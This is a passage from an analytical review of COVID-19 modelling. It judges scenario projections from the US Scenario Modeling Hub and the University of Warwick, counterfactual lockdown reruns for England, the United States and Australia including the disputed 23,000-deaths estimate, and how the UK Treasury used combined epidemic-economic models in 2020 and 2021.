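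The pooled projections easily beat the assumption that numbers would stay where they were. That assumption is a weak one in an epidemic that moves in waves, but the comparison matters to officials who would otherwise plan around current numbers. The projections did worse than the four-week forecasts of the other American project, the Forecast Hub, especially on deaths. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the scenario teams, because the forecasters could update their predictions every week, while a scenario team had to project up to a year ahead from one starting point. The evaluation partly offsets this disadvantage by choosing afterwards the scenario closest to what happened.

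The projections correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing and 34% for assuming that the current trend would continue. They were worst at predicting rises. When numbers rose, the middle projection showed a rise only 24% of the time and a fall 23% of the time. A user who looked only at the middle projection would often get no warning of rises, which are when officials decide on restrictions. The upper part of the range predicted 46% of rises but gave more false alarms.

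#### How variants upset the scenarios

Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of the 28 factors in the scenarios, and the real value fell between the low and high assumptions for 14 of those 19. When it fell outside that range, the factor was usually vaccine uptake. In two rounds, for example, every scenario assumed uptake that was either too low or too high.

New variants did more damage to the projections. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had left out became dominant before the projections ended, after 22 weeks on average. Alpha did so in April 2021, Delta in June and Omicron in December. A projection that nominally covers six months or a year may therefore be useful for a much shorter time, and users cannot know in advance how long.

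Projections could be poor even when the scenarios' assumptions were realistic. In two rounds in summer 2021, the scenarios included a realistic range for Delta's transmissibility, but the teams missed both the timing and the size of the wave and had their worst scores. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection waned faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in ways other than transmissibility, and that people became less careful after a quiet early summer.

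By contrast, the Hub's Omicron projections, published on 31 December 2021 and revised 11 days later, captured the wave's size and speed and beat the four-week forecasts on cases and hospital admissions. Early data from South Africa helped, as did fairly stable behaviour during the short wave. The next round, which looked a year ahead, did badly. All the teams used the same average duration of immunity, but some of their models gave very different results depending on how protection declined over time.

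A sound model should usually have its lowest error under the scenario closest to what happened. The models did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a less realistic scenario gave a lower error, so a low error doesn't necessarily mean that a model is sound.

The scores also don't show whether the models correctly estimated the effect of restrictions such as business closures, which matters most for a lockdown tool. The early rounds included assumptions about restrictions and how well people obeyed them, but Howerton and colleagues found no data detailed enough to tell which assumption had been closer to the truth, so they treated all the restriction scenarios as equally realistic. The evaluation supports the Hub's projections of the epidemic's course, mostly under different assumptions about vaccines and variants.

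The scored period ends in March 2023, when Johns Hopkins University stopped publishing the case and death counts that the evaluation used. The Hub continued, and in June 2023 it released a "mega round" of six scenarios reaching two years ahead, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. It had also extended the method to influenza in 2022. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software for such projects, including standard code for combining and evaluating projections. Wider use of that code would make it easier for outsiders to repeat a project's scoring.

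### England's reopening in 2021

England left its third lockdown in steps between March and July 2021, and three university groups projected the effects of each step for the government. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022) compare the six sets of projections from one of those groups, at the University of Warwick, with what happened. They judge by eye whether hospital admissions fell inside the 95% ranges. They did not calculate a formal score because they thought no model could account for unforeseeable changes in behaviour, treatment and variants. The Warwick modellers were assessing their own work, as the Hub's members were in the American evaluation.

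The last step, which would remove all legal limits on social contact, was due on 21 June. On 8 June, with Delta spreading quickly, the Warwick group projected a large wave of hospital admissions under its default assumptions, and a later, smaller wave if the step was delayed. *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* reached a similar conclusion that month. The government moved the step to 19 July, so nobody can check the projections for a June reopening. By the new date, 87.5% of adults had received at least one dose of vaccine and 68.2% had received two, according to *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England*.

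How well the projections matched the reopening that took place depended on their vaccine assumptions. The 8 June projections used default, cautious and optimistic assumptions. Actual hospital admissions were lower than in the default projection but stayed well inside the range of the optimistic one until September. Later studies found that the optimistic assumptions about vaccine protection had been the most realistic.

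The earlier projections are harder to judge, because their errors partly cancelled:

| Warwick projections | Main errors in the assumptions | Projected hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Too much mixing after reopening, vaccine protection too low, no Delta | About the right scale |
| 29 March | Too much mixing, no Delta | Very close until late July in the version with milder summer spread |
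| 4 May | Too much mixing, no Delta | Too low |
| 8 June | Too much mixing, default vaccine protection too low | Default too high, optimistic version close |
| 6 July | No sudden changes in mixing | Mostly inside the combined range of seven assumptions |
| 12 October | Some bias in estimated mixing, no Omicron | Missed the October rise and the Omicron wave |

Keeling and colleagues estimate that Delta was 67% more transmissible than Alpha. If a model left out both Delta and people's extra caution, the two errors would cancel if that caution cut transmission by 40%, since 1.67 × 0.6 is about 1. Something like this happened in the March projections. In July, the hospital curve alone would have made the model look accurate, although it had the wrong variant and the wrong behaviour.

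The July projections missed two changes in mixing. Their seven scenarios covered different speeds of return to normal life, but mixing rose sharply during the European football championship in June and July. Infections then rose, huge numbers of people received alerts from the National Health Service's contact-tracing app telling them to isolate, and mixing fell again in what newspapers called the "pingdemic". The group's June projections had shown a single wave, but admissions stayed on a high plateau for about four months.

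#### The charge of pessimism

Critics accused the modellers of projecting far worse outcomes than the ones that followed, and some of the assumptions were too pessimistic. In all of the first four sets of projections, the modellers assumed that people would mix more after each step than they did, and early estimates of vaccine protection were usually a little too low. These errors repeatedly made the projections worse than they should have been, which suggests a bias. The modellers had assumed that behaviour would change as soon as the law did, but people became careful quickly when restrictions began and relaxed slowly when they ended. From July, the modellers assumed a gradual return to earlier levels of mixing.

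The charge is less convincing for projected admissions, which were too low in May. Projected deaths were too high in the February and March sets, and Keeling and colleagues think better treatment probably explains this. Small differences in an input also have large effects on deaths. For example, if a vaccine prevents 99% of deaths instead of 98%, deaths among vaccinated people halve.

The modellers reply that their scenarios illustrated what might happen under stated assumptions and were not predictions. A government that wants to know whether its hospitals could cope needs to see cautious assumptions, and if the bad outcome does not occur, that does not show the caution was wrong. Keeling and colleagues add that a true prediction would have to allow for every possible change in behaviour and every new variant, so its range would probably be too wide to be useful.

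The reply does not hold for a central or default scenario, because readers take such a scenario as the most likely one. Keeling and colleagues partly accept this, writing that projections must "remain broadly consistent with the realised epidemic" to be useful for planning. The wide ranges also weaken this test. The July projections combined the ranges from seven different assumptions, and a range that wide can contain the outcome without being much use to officials.

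#### Omicron

The October projections assumed no new variant would appear over the winter, so Omicron made them obsolete within two months. Warnings about Omicron in December 2021 led people in England to cut their contacts markedly over Christmas and the New Year, though no law required it. A scenario in which behaviour changes only when the rules do would therefore overstate the wave, even if its assumptions about the virus were right.

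The warnings clearly altered the conditions of the projections, which makes it difficult to judge from death counts whether the projections were too pessimistic. A low toll could mean that the modellers had overestimated Omicron's severity, that the public had acted on the warnings, or both. The fair test would be to rerun the original model with the behaviour that the data later revealed. If projected deaths were still far too high, the assumptions about the virus or immunity would be wrong. If they were close to the recorded number, the modellers would have been right about Omicron but wrong about how people would behave.

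### The economic half

The evaluations of the Hub and Warwick projections cover cases, hospital patients and deaths, but not economic projections, and the COVID-19 Simulator made no economic projections. These three cases therefore don't test whether a tool can project the economic cost of a lockdown. Keeling and colleagues recommend publishing epidemic projections together with economic and social ones, so that the public can see the trade-offs.

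Projections of lost output could be checked the same way, by entering a country's actual closures and recorded level of illness into a tool such as DAEDALUS and comparing the projected output of each sector with the national accounts. The other parts of the total cost are much harder to check. The earnings that children lose because of school closures will not be fully known for decades, and no later data can confirm the value that a user places on a life-year.

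A tool could project economic output accurately and still be wrong about the effect of a lockdown. In the American border study described earlier, visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, but lockdown orders explained only 7 of those points. A tool that attributed the whole fall to the orders would match the recorded fall but overstate their effect more than eightfold. Catching that error would require comparing the projected difference between two policies with the actual difference between similar places that adopted them.

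## Reruns of the past with a different lockdown

Once an epidemic is over, modellers can fit a model to the recorded deaths instead of guessing R0 and the starting date, then change the lockdown and run the model again. This avoids the main cause of failure in scenario projections, the arrival of unexpected variants or vaccines, because modellers already know which ones appeared and when.

### How a rerun works

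The modeller lets the transmission rate change over time and finds the values that best match the data. Suppose the fit gives an R of 2.8 until 23 March and 0.7 afterwards. To simulate a lockdown a week earlier, the modeller moves the drop to 16 March and changes nothing else.

The rerun therefore treats the whole drop as the effect of the lockdown and assumes that a lockdown a week earlier would have caused an equally large drop. Even if half of the drop came from frightened people who would have stayed at home anyway, the rerun shifts all of it a week earlier. A close match to recorded deaths doesn't show that the lockdown caused the drop, because a model in which fear caused it can match the deaths equally well.

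Reruns of 2020 differ widely in how much effect lockdown has. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) modelled England in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Irons and Raftery (2025) modelled the United States in *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions*. Kompas, Grafton and colleagues (2021) modelled Australia in *Health and economic costs of early and delayed suppression*.

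| Rerun | R without restrictions | R under the strictest restrictions | Cut in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| England (Knock and colleagues) | 2.8 | 0.68 | 76% |
| United States (Irons and Raftery) | 2.3 | 1.14 | 50% |
| Australia (Kompas and colleagues) | 2.48 | 0.09 | 96.5% |

The American figure is lower partly because Irons and Raftery estimated voluntary distancing separately, at a further 11%. The other two studies' estimates combine the effect of the restrictions on transmission with that of anything else that changed in the same weeks.

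### England, one week earlier

Knock and colleagues fitted their model to each of England's seven health service regions, using deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, antibody surveys and test results up to 2 December 2020. The model estimates 48,600 deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July. Locking down a week earlier lowers the estimate to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400, and locking down a week later raises it to 132,800.

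The difference of 23,000 is the middle of a wide range, from about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths. The first version of the study, *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, 2020), reported a fall from 36,700 deaths to 15,700, which is 57% instead of 47%. The model by Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar described earlier estimated a smaller reduction in deaths for the whole United Kingdom. For a lockdown one week later, it estimated only about a quarter of the 84,200 extra deaths in the published English model. The end dates and areas differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large.

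Stopping the count on 1 July also leaves out the second wave. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have made that wave larger, unless the government also brought its autumn measures forward. At their initial fatality rate of 1%, 23,000 deaths correspond to 2.3 million infections. If all those people had caught the virus later, about 18,200 would still have died at the 0.79% rate they estimate for the end of the first wave. The number of deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented in the long run therefore depends on what the government did in the autumn and on how many of those people were vaccinated before catching the virus.

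### The Inquiry's claim

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its report on political decision-making on 20 November 2025. The executive summary said that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The next day, Ireland's (2025) report for the British Medical Association, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, opened by saying there "would have been" that many fewer deaths.

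The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation traced the 48% figure to Neil Ferguson's evidence and the paper by Knock and colleagues, which Ferguson co-wrote. In a February 2026 letter to the Inquiry, it said that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the figure and could mislead the public.

It also asked Ferguson which policy the model had simulated. He confirmed that the rerun moved the lockdown from 23 to 16 March and the voluntary measures, which included advice to work from home, from 16 to 9 March. The Inquiry's summary mentioned only the earlier lockdown. The regulator acknowledged that the paper had not stated explicitly that the rerun moved both.

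Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive and promised stronger checks on the statistics in future summaries. He noted that the main report says "estimated" and "could have". He wrote that Hallett had relied on all the evidence, including a consensus among witnesses that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. On the voluntary measures, he replied that the clarification "does not change the position", because the report already explained that modelling is uncertain.

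That answer is weak because the model simulated a different policy, and a wider range around 23,000 would not fix that. An invented country shows how much the difference can matter. Infections there double every five days and reach 20,000 a day on 16 March, when voluntary measures begin. After a lockdown on 23 March, they halve every ten days. The table shows how much acting a week earlier would reduce total infections, and therefore deaths if the fatality rate stays the same.

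| Infections in the week of voluntary measures | Only the lockdown moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 53% | 62% |
| Stay level | 24% | 62% |
| Fall as fast as under lockdown | 0% | 62% |

Moving both measures a week earlier removes one week of unchecked growth, whichever of them ended that growth. The better the voluntary measures were already working, the fewer lives an earlier lockdown alone would have saved. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the lives saved by starting the whole British response a week earlier. It also depends on the assumption that people would have followed advice on 9 March as closely as they did on 16 March, although England had recorded its first COVID-19 death only on 5 March.

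### Were infections already falling?

In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the first version of the model to test how much its conclusions depended on its assumptions. Knock and colleagues had let the trend in transmission change direction only at 12 dates, most of them dates of government announcements or new rules. These included 16, 23 and 25 March, but not 20 March, when schools, pubs and restaurants closed. Wood and Wit replaced the fixed dates with a flexible curve that could bend at any time to fit the data.

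That change alone brought R on the eve of the first lockdown down from well above 1 to about 1. They then corrected two delays. The original model used 4.6 days for the average time from infection to symptoms, while the paper it cited gave 5.5. It also used a median time from symptoms to hospital in place of the average. Longer delays mean that people admitted on a given day were infected earlier. In the corrected model, R was probably below 1 some days before both the March and November lockdowns.

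Other data point the same way. In a large antibody survey, the dates when infected people said their symptoms began suggest that infections peaked about nine days before the first lockdown. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, reached a similar result by working back from deaths.

The reconstruction fits hospital data poorly in some regions, partly because it leaves out infections caught in hospital, and Wood and Wit say that their ranges understate the uncertainty. They conclude that other measures may have done much more than Knock and colleagues allowed, but not that lockdowns had no effect. They find that the model offers "no sound basis" for counting the deaths under a different lockdown date. One reason is that the fitted curve also reflects the weather and people's spontaneous caution, which no government could have made happen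 earlier.

If they are right about the timing, England was closer to the lower rows of the table than to the top one. That would weaken the Inquiry's sentence about a mandatory lockdown much more than it would weaken the claim that acting a week earlier would have saved many lives.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics who have long criticised the case for lockdowns, attacked the report on the day it came out. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), they wrote that its reasoning "often takes premises at face value". Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports their later objections to the 23,000:

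- The model depends on assumptions about spread and behaviour that nobody can test.
- It mixes the effect of legal restrictions with that of voluntary changes.
- It was a scenario exercise and not a peer-reviewed study in a journal.
- The Inquiry criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts, then presented a scenario as fact.

The first objection applies to every rerun, so it is more a reason to state wide ranges than to reject this estimate. The second, which the regulator also raised, is the most serious. The third is wrong, because the study appeared in *Science Translational Medicine* in July 2021. In a separate article, Heneghan argued that the Inquiry should have begun by asking whether lockdown worked at all, and proposed comparing other countries with Sweden.

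### The United States with open schools

The English rerun does not estimate the economic cost of an extra week of restrictions. Irons and Raftery estimated both deaths and costs. For each American state, they estimated weekly transmission in 2020, then how much of its variation was associated with each of 11 measures. They accounted for deaths and recent infections in the previous week so that the model would not attribute the effects of people's own caution to the measures. They then reran the year under other policies and searched for the one with the lowest total cost.

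| Measure | Cut in R | Cost in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask mandates | 19.0% | $2.24 per person per week |
| Six social-distancing measures together | 18.9% | 4% fall in employment |
| School closures | 8.2% | Lost learning, plus 0.2% of GDP per four weeks for parents' missed work |
| Contact tracing | 6.4% | $66.50 per case |
| Workplace closures | 5.3% | 4% fall in employment |
| Testing | 3.9% | $100 per test |

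The effects are uncertain. The 95% range for masks runs from 6.1% to 28.5%, and for school closures from 1.5% to 20.2%. The reruns gave these national results, with each death valued at $4.47 million:

| Policy in 2020 | Deaths | Total cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 1,240,000 | $21,000 |
| The actual policies | 374,600 | $13,800 |
| The actual policies without school closures | 456,700 | $10,300 |
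| Every measure at full strength all year | 98,900 | $11,900 |
| Lowest-cost policy | 179,700 | $5,800 |

The lowest-cost policy keeps masks, testing, contact tracing and social distancing in place throughout, tightens workplace closures during each wave, and closes schools only for their usual holidays. It costs a total of $1.9 trillion, compared with $4.6 trillion for the states' actual policies. The central estimate is 195,500 fewer deaths, and Irons and Raftery say the policy would have saved more than 100,000 lives "with high probability".

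They estimate that school closures saved 77,200 lives and cost $2 trillion in lost learning, or $25.9 million per death prevented. The finding rests mainly on how they priced that learning. They assumed that:

- the first 16 weeks of closure, equal to a year's normal holidays, cost no learning
- each further week costs less than the one before, as remote teaching improves
- the total loss cannot exceed 0.35 of a school-year
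- losing a third of a school-year costs 9% of a year's GDP

The maximum loss is about 9.5% of GDP, or $2 trillion, so the estimate is close to the most that these assumptions allow. Valuing the same loss at 27% of GDP per school-year, the DAEDALUS value for high-income countries, also gives about 9.5%. Irons and Raftery call their figure conservative, and it is at the low end of what they found. Another estimate they cite puts the cost of losing a third of a year at 69% of GDP. The 9% estimate also assumes that remote lessons are 90% as effective as ordinary ones. Since the loss of 0.35 school-years was measured and already reflects the benefit of remote lessons, the calculation seems to count that benefit twice.

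Attributing the whole 0.35 learning deficit to closed schools, however, overstates the cost of closures. That figure is an average across 15 countries, and some of the deficit had other causes. Irons and Raftery acknowledge that open schools would also have lost teaching time to illness. At $4.47 million each, the deaths prevented are worth about $345 billion, and avoiding the other costs of infection adds roughly $60 billion. These benefits match or exceed the cost of the closures only if closures caused about a fifth of the estimated loss or less. At the study's higher value of $10.63 million per death, that share rises to about 44%. The case against long closures is therefore strong at the lower value but less secure at the higher one.

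Irons and Raftery suggest that a short school closure in spring 2020, made up with summer teaching, might still have been worthwhile. Their analysis gave each measure the same effect all year, but the European studies described earlier found that closing schools had a far larger effect in the first wave than in the second.

In Spokane Public Radio's *Were school covid closures worth it* (2025), Raftery said the measures overall "worked extremely well", but the station lists stay-at-home orders among those he considered less cost-effective. The published analysis gives little support for singling out these orders, because it estimates their cost only as part of the package of six measures, and the best policy keeps that package in place all year.

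The best policy was also computed with hindsight, using effects estimated from data for all of 2020, which no governor had in March. It shows what states could have achieved with that knowledge, so it is a poor standard for judging the decisions they made without it.

### Australia, two to four weeks later

Australia locked down in late March 2020 and had 102 deaths by the end of May. Kompas and colleagues fitted a model to the outbreak up to 20 April, checked it against data from the next three weeks, and then reran it with the restrictions starting later.

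| Policy | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Restrictions as they happened | 100 |
| 14 days later | 2,144 |
| 21 days later | 9,074 |
| 28 days later | 35,374 |
| No suppression | 112,000 to 260,000 |

After the first two weeks, each further week multiplies deaths by about four, compared with 2.7 in the English model. The range in the last row comes from using two fatality rates, 0.7% and 1.67%. The higher one is a case fatality rate, so it overstates the risk.

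The check against later weeks is a strength, but it tests only the lockdown that happened. In the fitted model, the restrictions cut transmission by 96.5%, leaving R at about 0.09. The cut includes voluntary distancing, and Australia was also quarantining travellers, so domestic rules probably explain only part of it. The delayed scenarios assume the same near-total cut after the virus has spread widely. If a late lockdown had left R at 0.68, as in England, infections would have fallen much more slowly and the delay would have caused more deaths than the model projects. Correcting this error would strengthen the case for acting early.

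Delaying the lockdown also brought no economic benefit. With a 21-day delay, severe restrictions last until the third week of July instead of the end of May. Because both policies include a lockdown, this comparison depends less on how much of the economic loss voluntary distancing would have caused anyway.

The comparison with no suppression depends heavily on its assumptions. Kompas and colleagues used business surveys taken during the lockdown to estimate its cost at A$52 billion over eight weeks, or A$66 billion to A$121 billion with the recovery included. They allowed for a global downturn but counted all the lost international tourism as a cost of lockdown, which they admit overstates it. In their scenario without suppression, nobody becomes more careful as deaths rise, and the costs come to between 13% and 48% of GDP. In one version, a third of the welfare loss comes from counting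 each day of illness among people who recovered as a full day of life lost.

They also calculated that 12,500 to 30,000 deaths would justify the lockdown's cost. Counting deaths alone gives a higher threshold. At their figures of A$213,000 per life-year and 6.9 years lost per death, each death costs A$1.47 million, so the lockdown breaks even at 45,000 to 82,000 deaths, depending on how fast the economy recovers. Bulgaria's wave in late 2020 killed 0.25% of its population despite people's caution, which would correspond to about 64,000 deaths in Australia. On that comparison, the lockdown is worth its cost only if the economy recovers quickly. If people's caution would have caused a third of the economic loss even without a lockdown order, the highest threshold falls to about 55,000 deaths, and the lockdown is worth its cost even with a slow recovery.

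## What happened when governments had such tools

In summer 2020, economists at the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, built a model that projected infections and economic output together. They showed the results to the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, about a month before ministers discussed a second lockdown. The British evidence on whether projections improve decisions consists of witness statements to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a morning of questioning and a set of interviews with officials. This is less direct than the best test, which would be to give projections to some officials and not to others, then compare what each group chose.

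The fullest account comes from Beckett (2023), who became the Treasury's chief economic adviser in 2023 and wrote its statement from archived documents and colleagues' recollections. Beckett says ministers often asked for work and responded to it in conversation, so there are fewer written records than usual. MacDougall (2025) says in her witness statement that the Treasury did not keep her email inbox after she stopped running its Economics Group in October 2020.

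### The first months

In March 2020, the Treasury's economists quickly built a labour supply model to estimate how many people would be unable to work if the government isolated the sick, quarantined their households or closed schools. The results went into ministers' briefings and speaking notes before the first lockdown. MacDougall points out that the model left out supply chains, consumer spending and business investment, so it did not count losses such as those of restaurants without customers.

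In April, the economists used NiGEM, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research's model of the world economy, to estimate how other countries' restrictions would affect Britain. They concluded that about a third of the pandemic's economic damage to Britain would come from abroad, mostly through weaker global demand in 2020. No British decision about lockdown could have avoided that part. The government included a summary in its Plan for Jobs in July.

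In May, the economists compared running the virus "hot", with few restrictions, and "cold", with many. Running it hot would cost less GDP if the virus stayed under control, but otherwise the government would have to lock down again at very high cost. They had invented the paths of infection, so they needed an epidemic model to estimate how likely the "hot" strategy was to fail.

### The combined model

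A small team in the Economics Group linked NiGEM to an SIR model, which is an SEIR model without the exposed state. In July 2020 they showed the first results to Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser.

The economists also had to decide how much people would change their behaviour without an order. In early August, they reviewed American research, including the border study described earlier. By its estimates, voluntary distancing accounted for about 50% to 90% of the fall in movement, spending and employment in spring 2020. Beckett writes that this range implied very different possible paths for infections and the economy in Britain.

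British GDP fell by more than 20% during the first lockdown. By a rough calculation, the restrictions cost about 10 percentage points of GDP if half of that fall came from voluntary changes in behaviour, and about 2 if 90% did.

The range matters just as much for infections. Suppose a lockdown lowers R from 2.8 to 0.7, and voluntary caution accounts for the same share of that drop as of the fall in spending. If that share is 50%, R without the order would be 1.75 and infections would double about every six days. If it is 90%, R would be 0.91 and the epidemic would slowly shrink. The economists could not narrow the range enough to tell whether advice alone could control the virus.

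The officials presented the model to Sunak on 18 August. It compared three options: minimal intervention; "Advise", in which the government would recommend precautions; and "Mandate", in which it would require them. The results pointed to a possible "sweet spot" under Advise if the government communicated well and kept doing so. The officials told him that the work was preliminary and that they could not draw firm conclusions from it.

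The next day, Sunak's office asked them to vary three assumptions: R, the fatality rate and immunity. Sunak received the new results on 28 August, including estimates of total excess deaths. Advise kept R close to 1, so its results depended heavily on the health assumptions. The risk of a materially worse health outcome was much greater under Advise than under Mandate, although small changes in the assumptions did not always produce a sharp rise in infections.

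An invented example shows why an R close to 1 is risky. It starts with 1,000 infections a day, and each round of infection takes five days. Advise holds R at 1.0 and Mandate holds it at 0.7.

| Strategy | Planned R | Daily infections after 85 days | Daily infections after 85 days if R is 10% higher than planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 1.0 | 1,000 | 5,050 |
| Mandate | 0.7 | 2 | 12 |

The same error multiplies infections by about five under both strategies. Under Mandate that still means only a few cases, but under Advise it could fill hospitals and force the lockdown the strategy was meant to avoid.

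The August results also suggested that the pandemic was unlikely to end soon without an effective vaccine or much better treatment, so either strategy would have to last a long time. Regulators approved vaccines within months, which strengthens the case for strict measures.

Deaths from causes other than COVID-19 were a significant part of the total under every strategy, though COVID-19 was the largest single cause. DAEDALUS does not count deaths from other causes.

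A careful user of such a tool should ask for other assumptions, but doing so can also be a way of searching for a preferred answer, one of the risks that reviewers of Salesforce's AI Economist identified. Beckett and MacDougall do not give the values that Sunak's office asked for. Whatever the motive, the tests weakened the case for the option that the first run had favoured.

Their statements also do not give the deaths or GDP losses that the model projected. Outsiders therefore cannot use them to check the model against what happened in autumn 2020, the way the Warwick modellers checked their projections against the 2021 reopening.

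### The September decision

By mid-September, infections were rising, and scientific advisers were proposing a "circuit breaker", a lockdown of two or three weeks, which ministers discussed on 21 September. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 06 November 2023* (2023) records a lawyer for the Inquiry going through the Treasury's briefing for Sunak with Lombardelli.

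The briefing advised him to "push back strongly" on the proposal. It warned that further measures were "likely to be catastrophic" for the economy, and an annex described severe effects on GDP, company revenues and jobs in sectors such as hospitality. The briefing did not estimate what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker. Lombardelli accepted that it seemed to lack this comparison, but said that other papers would have covered the virus and that the Treasury consistently advised that controlling the virus was best for the economy.

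The annex called the monthly effects of the first lockdown a "reasonable proxy" for those of a circuit breaker. But the Treasury's own review in August had attributed 50% to 90% of such a fall to voluntary behaviour. If people had reacted to an autumn wave as they did in spring, the circuit breaker would have caused only 10% to 50% of a comparable fall.

Lombardelli said the Treasury could not calculate the cost of a lockdown because nobody knew how people and businesses would have behaved without one. Joyce (2025), in *Economic policy during Covid-19*, a report that the Inquiry commissioned, also calls the effects of the pandemic and the restrictions very difficult to separate. This is a good reason not to give ministers a single figure, and also a reason not to call a measure "catastrophic", since that judgement depends on the same unknown comparison. A range would have been possible. The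 Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, notes that Bank of England staff were estimating how much of the change in behaviour was voluntary as early as May 2020.

The government rejected the circuit breaker, then asked Parliament to approve a national lockdown in November. The combined model seems to have had little influence on the September decision. Sunak had received its warning about Advise less than four weeks earlier, and the briefing extracts the lawyer read out did not mention it. But the prime minister made the decision, with advice from many people, and the Inquiry's hearing did not establish what he would have chosen if he had seen the August results.

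The government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) also met on the day of the ministers' meeting. Its minutes noted that policymakers would need to consider economic effects, and that this work was under way "under the auspices of the Chief Economist". Lombardelli told the Inquiry that she was not at the SAGE meeting, that nobody had checked the wording with her and that she did not know which work the minutes referred to. SAGE was relying for the economics on the Treasury, which was relying on SAGE for the likely course of the epidemic.

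### Who saw the model

MacDougall writes that her colleagues kept officials in the Covid-19 Taskforce informed of the model's progress and of Sunak's interest in it. The taskforce, part of the Cabinet Office, coordinated the government's response. She knew of no wider use of the model in government while she was at the Economics Group.

The Institute for Government interviewed more than 50 people, including current and former officials. It reports that the Treasury a few times told other departments that it had not done this kind of modelling when it had. Most interviewees elsewhere in government said the Treasury shared evidence "tactically", when the evidence supported its position. The Treasury rejected this account, and Lombardelli told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it had shared its analysis "very, very freely".

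The two accounts may partly describe different things. The Treasury sent every department a weekly summary of the latest economic data, and the Institute for Government praises the Treasury's work on real-time indicators. The institute's complaint is about projections of what a policy would do. Many of the interviewees who described the Treasury's conduct also came from departments that had been arguing with it, which weakens the interviews as evidence.

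Accounts also disagree about outside experts. Beckett says that in July 2020 officials presented their own analysis to economists from Imperial College and the London School of Economics, among others. The Institute for Government calls the exchange one-way, and reports that three economists who had spoken at Treasury events later wrote that they had no idea what modelling the Treasury had done.

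Utah's modelling groups met weekly to compare assumptions. In London, senior analysts from the Treasury, the health department and other bodies began meeting weekly only in November 2020. James Benford, who succeeded MacDougall that month, wrote that the meetings were invaluable and that having them earlier would have been useful (*Witness Statement of James Benford*, 2025).

### The vaccine runs

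Once vaccines were close, the Treasury adapted the model to estimate how far vaccination would allow the government to lift restrictions. Sunak saw early results on 18 December 2020. They covered a range of assumptions about how well vaccines worked, and compared lifting all restrictions with lifting some once the priority groups had received their doses.

Benford writes that vaccines could allow the government to lift some restrictions without a large wave of hospital admissions. Beckett writes that a further wave was possible because immunity from vaccines might not bring R below 1. These conclusions are compatible and stress different parts of the same result. Both officials report that the path of the virus depended heavily on how well vaccines stopped people from passing it on, which nobody yet knew.

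If R would be 2.8 without restrictions or immunity, vaccinating half the population with a vaccine that prevents 90% of transmission lowers it to 1.54. With a vaccine that prevents illness but no transmission, R stays at 2.8. The virus spreads in both cases, but a vaccine that protects the people most likely to become seriously ill keeps many of them out of hospital.

Sunak then asked how the speed of reopening would interact with changes to economic support, and on 15 January 2021 officials sent him updated results that also drew on modelling from Imperial College and the University of Warwick. In February, the government relied on projections from SPI-M, SAGE's modelling subgroup, when it wrote its plan for leaving lockdown. The Treasury helped decide which scenarios SPI-M would model.

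### A simple model for officials

The Institute for Government argues that ministers would have gained more from a simple model that let them enter their own assumptions and goals than from a highly complex one, which would not have given them a clear answer. A minister could then have seen what they would have to believe about the virus or people's behaviour for a restriction to be worthwhile. The Epidemic Forecasting project's online calculator offered something similar in 2020 for infections, but not for economic costs.

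In late 2020, British officials got a simple epidemic model built by the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a government unit that tracked outbreaks. They called it the "toy model". Analysts in several departments could change its assumptions about the current rate of spread or future restrictions and see how projected infections would respond. The model did not include the economy.

Angela McLean, then the government's deputy chief scientific adviser, soon objected to the toy model. She wrote in an email that the Treasury had altered it after she had checked its quality. She said she no longer endorsed its results and had no confidence in the Treasury's ability to adapt even a simple model. Lombardelli told the Inquiry that she had not worked on the toy model and did not know the details.

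Benford remembers it much more favourably. In December 2020 or January 2021, some people at a meeting objected to colleagues running the toy model over long periods. Benford writes that the discussion led to a better-specified request to SPI-M for projections from more sophisticated models. He also recalls that the Treasury challenged an estimate of R that lagged behind falling case numbers, and that this led to a more timely estimate. Benford ran the Treasury's Economics Group, so he was not a neutral observer, but he gives specific examples of non-specialists improving the questions that specialists answered.

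McLean's email shows the risk of the same arrangement. After a user changes the model, people who see the results may still assume that the original expert endorses them.

The toy model was also useful when a new variant appeared and better modelling was not ready. In May 2021, Treasury officials used it to illustrate the danger of new variants. They concentrated on Beta because there was more data on how well vaccines worked against it, but they also flagged Delta. In December 2021, they used the model to give Sunak a first, very uncertain range of outcomes for Omicron, then switched to SPI-M's projections when those arrived.

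### Reopening in 2021

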